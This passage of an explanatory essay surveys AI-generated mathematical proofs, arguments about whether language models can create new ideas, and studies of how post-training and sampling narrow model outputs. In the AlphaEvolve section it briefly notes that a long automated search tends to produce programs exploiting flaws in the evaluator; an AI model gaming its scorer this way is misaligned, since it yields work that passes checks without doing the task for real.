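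The strongest model tested solved 14% of the proof problems and none of the construction problems. Conventional theorem-proving programs settled only 2.2% of the 4,141 laws that earlier screening had left unresolved. Giving them twenty times as much computing added only 0.6 percentage points, so more searching by known methods evidently isn't enough to settle most of these laws.

This is good evidence that a model cannot reliably invent a structure on demand. Models can sometimes invent one, though, since the May counterexample and the Unique Games code were both new constructions. The test also used a fixed procedure and predates OpenAI's October release, whose model made no progress on about nine problems in ten. If models' inventiveness is real but uneven, they could solve 372 open problems and still build none of the structures in a benchmark.

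### Collins on closed domains and new language

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed domain, one with fixed rules or data that people have already cleaned. These include discoveries that people could never make because they lack the speed or endurance. He would therefore not be surprised that computers can solve open problems in mathematics.

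Collins's objection concerns science where people still disagree about what to look for and what counts as a result. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins replies that BACON found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws. Kepler first had to decide which observations to trust.

Collins argues that scientists make such decisions as members of a group. A language like English belongs to a society, and no individual controls how it develops. Scientists likewise learn what to take seriously by working and talking with other specialists, and together they find words for problems nobody foresaw. Language models imitate membership of these groups by learning from what the groups write.

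Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, describe how specialists in gravitational-wave physics chose to ignore a fringe paper largely because of unwritten knowledge they had built up in conversation. A model with access only to published papers would miss those conversations, which matter most when knowledge is new.

Collins and Thorne also discuss a variant of a well-known game-show puzzle that ChatGPT failed in 2023 and later models solved. They attribute the improvement to changes in what people had written, or to manual corrections, and conclude that the intelligence is in the humans. The 2026 proofs suggest that this explanation does not cover everything models do. Nobody had written a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that a model could learn from, although people had written about many of the methods such a proof might use.

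The proofs also complicate the claim about language, because mathematicians invent language too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls that he made his reputation by solving a classical problem, but that his real innovation was a set of definitions he had written earlier. One of them was the "magic ingredient" in his solution, and the definitions later appeared in a 700-page book on the subject. If Moshkovitz is right about the new code, a model has invented a concept of this general kind. It will become part of the field's language only if other people find uses for it.

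Much of Collins's argument still holds. People chose the 4,000 problems, stated them precisely and agreed in advance on what would count as an answer. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also decide what the good conjectures should be. The proofs don't test whether a model can do that, or whether it could have made Kepler's decisions about messy observations. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had trouble with a similar kind of judgement.

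But the argument doesn't establish that models could never do these things. It depends on models having no access to specialists' conversations, and Collins and Thorne acknowledge that this may change. A model with access to years of a laboratory's meetings would have some of what they say is missing.

### A correct proof that people do not yet understand

The Riemann proof passed every check its readers could run. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted it. The Lean community also confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

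None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. The proof came with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the same day, another mathematician published a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written for human readers. Torres reports that people using AI models found problems in it within hours.

Mathematicians do have an outline of the correct one. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps:

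1. Arithmetic methods put an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers, throughout ranges that can start as far out as one likes.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push those sums past the limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any zero on one side of the middle line with one on the other. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

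Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which is also the step people understand least. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide that he wrote with the help of several models. As of 22 November, it reduced the main inequality to thirteen simpler statements but did not prove any of them outright. The Lean code proves the inequality, so the hypothesis isn't in doubt, but the guide lacks an account of that part that a person could follow.

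In late November, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a public project that, according to Torres, would coordinate the work of checking and simplifying the code, turn it into a readable proof, organise the earlier research it relates to, and examine any new mathematics in it. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Specialists can be sure that the theorem is new, but they will not know how original the proof is until they have separated its new ideas from the borrowed ones.

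Understanding a proof also affects what people can do with it. In an update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson predicts that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 solutions if they understood them. Moshkovitz suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture has another proof, based on a more natural code. Such a proof might help people see why the theorem is true, though it would not make the theorem more certain.

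## Why models return to expected ideas, and what widens the range

A language model can come up with a new idea in a proof and still give nearly everyone the same answer to an ordinary question. Researchers can only detect this sameness by comparing many answers.

### Good lists made of the same words

Psychologists already had tests of how widely people's ideas range. In the alternate uses task, someone lists unusual uses for a common object, such as a shoe or a hammer. In the divergent association task, someone lists ten words as different from one another as possible. According to Silicon Canals, a program converts each of the first seven valid words into numbers that reflect the contexts it appears in, measures the distance between the words in each of the 21 pairs, and multiplies the average by 100.

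The largest comparison of people and models on the second task appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Dawei Wang, Haipeng Shen and their colleagues collected lists from about 10,000 people and 200,000 lists from models. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that both groups had an average score of about 79. People's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, and the models' from 70 to 85. A random sample of 1,000 words from each group contained 577 different words for people and 181 for models.

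The count of different words is better evidence of the models' narrow range than the spread of scores, which is wide among people partly because some of them wrote poor lists. The average score can't reveal repetition, because each score compares only the words within one list. A model could repeat one excellent list and score highly every time. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, GPT-4 beat the human average, but a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, scored lower and put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists.

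The comparison is between thousands of people who answered separately and a few models that answered repeatedly, and one person answering many times would repeat words too. But it does reflect how people use chatbots, since millions of them consult the same few models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a 2026 review, also cautions that these tests are older than the models, so their training data may have included the tests.

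Work that people do with AI can show the same pattern. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an AI agent made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, but their ads as a whole were less varied.

Larger models don't reliably have a wider range. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gave the word task to 35 models, the largest more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and found that divergent creativity improved less and less as size increased. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured semantic entropy instead. They sampled ten possible next steps in a solution, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how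 evenly the model spread its probability over the groups. This measure matched people's judgements of breadth somewhat better than embedding similarity did. Semantic entropy stayed level or fell as models became larger or newer, although the models compared, from the Llama and Vicuna families, are now old.

### The "artificial hivemind" and its critics

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The match is less surprising because both models come from the same company,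 but DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o also shared whole phrases when they described a phone case.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. But two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

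Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting intended to increase variety. So shared subject matter explains much, but not all, of the similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. In the reanalysis, 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, with many rarer images making up the rest. In new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% mentioned a river. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers still showed very little variety. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example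 makes the general problem look worse than it is.

Neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online, but suspected that models had written most of them. *Argument Collapse* provides stronger evidence of convergence because it includes essays by both people and models on the same questions.

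Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested whether different companies' models have become more alike over time. They gave the alternate uses task and Jiang and colleagues' 100 everyday requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, then compared models that different companies had released at around the same time. The average distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the alternate uses task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the everyday requests.

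The larger fall in distance may partly reflect lists becoming more alike in length or layout, because the researchers compared each model's whole list of uses as a single text. Each model also answered each prompt only once. The trend doesn't support the hope that better models will become less alike without intervention, but it doesn't show how much of the change is in the ideas.

### Research ideas that connect other people's work

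In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan examined the kinds of idea that models propose. For each of 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. Nine models then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. GPT-5.4 mini labelled every idea with one of seven motivations and one of seven methods.

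| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate bodies of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across the seven motivations (1 is perfectly even) | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Evenness across the seven methods | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

When the researchers reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and in 2.4% of the human ones. Human ideas were about ten times as likely to "replace" something, such as one faulty part of an existing method.

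Connecting separate findings can be valuable, as Swanson's proposal about fish oil was. It becomes a weakness only when a model does it repeatedly. In automatic ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were slightly more specific than the human ones and contained less stock phrasing. Someone who read only one of them would have had no reason to complain, but about 35% of them would have needed a different motivation to match the human mix.

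The task itself encourages bridging, because a model given several papers and told to find gaps across them will naturally try to connect them. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and the preference for bridging remained, but the models still worked from a small set of abstracts. The human authors could draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of reading. Their ideas had also passed peer review, where reviewers may have rejected many obvious combinations.

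### How familiar answers gain ground in training

One proposed cause is that common ideas dominate the text that models learn from. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to name one American state at a time, and the models kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a set of states with a probability for each, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large public collection of training text. The text therefore seems to influence which answers models give first. But the model had learned a wider range than its single answers showed, so something else must be narrowing them.

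Zhang and colleagues argue that models return to expected ideas partly because the people who rate answers during post-training prefer predictable ones. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and used a base model, which has had no post-training, to calculate how probable each answer was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The pairs were matched only on correctness, though, so raters may have preferred some of the more probable answers partly because they were clearer.

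Their model of what happens next treats the reward for an answer as

reward = quality + α ln p,

where p is the answer's probability before post-training and α is the raters' preference for familiar text. Post-training usually also penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a strength β. Among equally good answers, the best strategy is then to make each new probability proportional to p raised to the power γ, where

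γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50% of its responses, to a thief in 30% and to a glacier in 20%, and the three metaphors are equally good. If α is 0.6 and the penalty β is 0.3, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16, so the river's share rises to 0.125/0.16, or 78%. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, γ rises to 7.

| Metaphor | Before post-training | γ = 3 | γ = 7 |
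|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 78% | 97% |
| Thief | 30% | 17% | 3% |
| Glacier | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |

A slight preference for the familiar is enough to break the tie, even if the raters don't dislike glaciers. Training then amplifies that preference.

Reward models may also narrow the range of ideas. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less well when answers were of similar quality, or when people disagreed about them. A reward model can therefore score one answer well above others that people on average like equally, and training will favour the higher-scoring answer.

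Post-training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on chosen examples can leave a model too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the examples. There is stronger evidence that training on preferences reduces variety.

### Planning a punchline one word at a time

Models may also return to expected ideas because they learn to predict one word, or piece of a word, at a time. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the joke's writer has to think of it first, because it determines which two subjects to bring together.

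They turned this into an artificial task. A network links each "parent" to several "children", and a model has to write two children followed by the parent they share. This is easy if the model chooses the parent first. But during training the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so it learns to look the parent up and gets no practice in choosing it beforehand. It then has to learn which children belong together pair by pair. With 10 parents and 20 children each, there are 200 parent-child links to learn, but about 4,000 pairings of children.

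The researchers scored models on the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Training a model with two billion parameters to predict several words at once raised this share nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks. The result shows a weakness in training models to predict one word at a time, but the models were small and the tasks were artificial puzzles, so it doesn't show how much that weakness limits leading models. Reasoning models can also write out a plan before answering, which the study did not test.

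### Whether predicting text rules out new ideas

Some people make the stronger claim that a system trained to minimise prediction error can only return an average of what people have already said. Shen makes a mild version of this claim in HKU Bulletin. He describes language models as regression models trained on human data, and uses this to explain the equal average scores on the word task. The article also states that AI cannot yet create new knowledge.

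Minimising prediction error pushes a model to learn the range of answers in its training text, rather than to collapse onto a single or average one. For each word, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the training text compares time to a river, a thief and a glacier in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, the model minimises its error by learning exactly those proportions. If it always predicted a river, it would give the thief a probability of 0, and its error would be infinite the first time the text compared time to a thief.

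A sentence that nobody has written can still have a probability above zero, because a model builds sentences piece by piece and can combine the pieces in new ways. In Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks, models trained on single words produced valid outputs missing from their training data, though fewer of them. Post-training can also reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, whether or not the result resembles existing text. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Lean has checked, is hard to describe as an average of earlier attempts.

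Prediction makes unusual ideas less likely and gives a model no way to favour the insightful ones over the mistaken ones.

### Asking for a wider set of answers

A different request may bring out ideas that a model has learned but rarely produces. In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%. In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one at a time, and it recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before post-training. Larger models gained more. However, quality falls if the user asks for too many answers at once, and someone still has to choose among them.

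Asking for many answers together seems to help even without the probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that asking for all the answers in one response produced a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. In *Argument Collapse*, models also produced more varied essays when they wrote a whole set together.

Gains in measured diversity can also overstate the gain in ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure of variety across all 15 models rose from 43.7 to 120.2, while the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that a model could classify did fall, from 48% to about 35%, but much of the extra variety was probably in the wording.

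Longer reasoning has had mixed effects on the range of ideas. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models' hypotheses varied more across papers than those of other models. In Chen and colleagues' test, turning on reasoning made two models repeat the same type of idea more often. The share of ideas that connected separate bodies of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The studies used different models and measures. Ideas can also vary widely in embedding space even when they all propose joining two existing methods.

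### Choosing among several models

Consulting several models helps if they tend to answer differently, but choosing them at random can make things worse. Liu and colleagues asked 18 fairly small open models for 50 answers each to requests from real users. They scored each set by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total, so a repeated answer added nothing to the score.

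| How they chose a model for each request | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 18.1% |
| The best model overall, every time | 23.8% |
| A program trained to predict the best model | 26.3% |
| The model that turned out to be best | 33.0% |

The best model overall was one of the smallest. It gave nearly 43 distinct answers out of 50, but their quality was low. The perfect choices in the last row gave fewer distinct answers, about 39, but of much higher quality. The trained program achieved little more than a quarter of the possible improvement. It also learned from an automatic judge's quality scores, and such judges can favour common ideas, as the reward models in *Argument Collapse* did.

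### When a program can recognise a good idea

Evolutionary search depends entirely on a scorer. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system keeps some of the best as starting points for the next round. One result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

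A search like this can keep a strange idea that a human rater would have passed over, because the evaluator measures only how well the program works. It takes a great deal of computing, since most of the changes fail. It also needs a score that is hard to cheat, because a long search is likely to produce programs that exploit any flaw in the evaluator. The city council could use AlphaEvolve to improve a bus timetable, where a program can add up the waiting times, but not to explain why trade fell on Mill Street.

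Developers can instead try to change what post-training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods. DivPO selects rare but good answers as training examples, while CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Both still need a way to tell good rare answers from bad ones, and in open-ended research, automatic judges of novelty often disagree with experts.

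Experts' ratings could supply the missing standard, as they did for Bao and colleagues' reward model. But those experts favoured hypotheses that resembled their own, so training on their ratings might produce more ideas they like but a narrower range overall.
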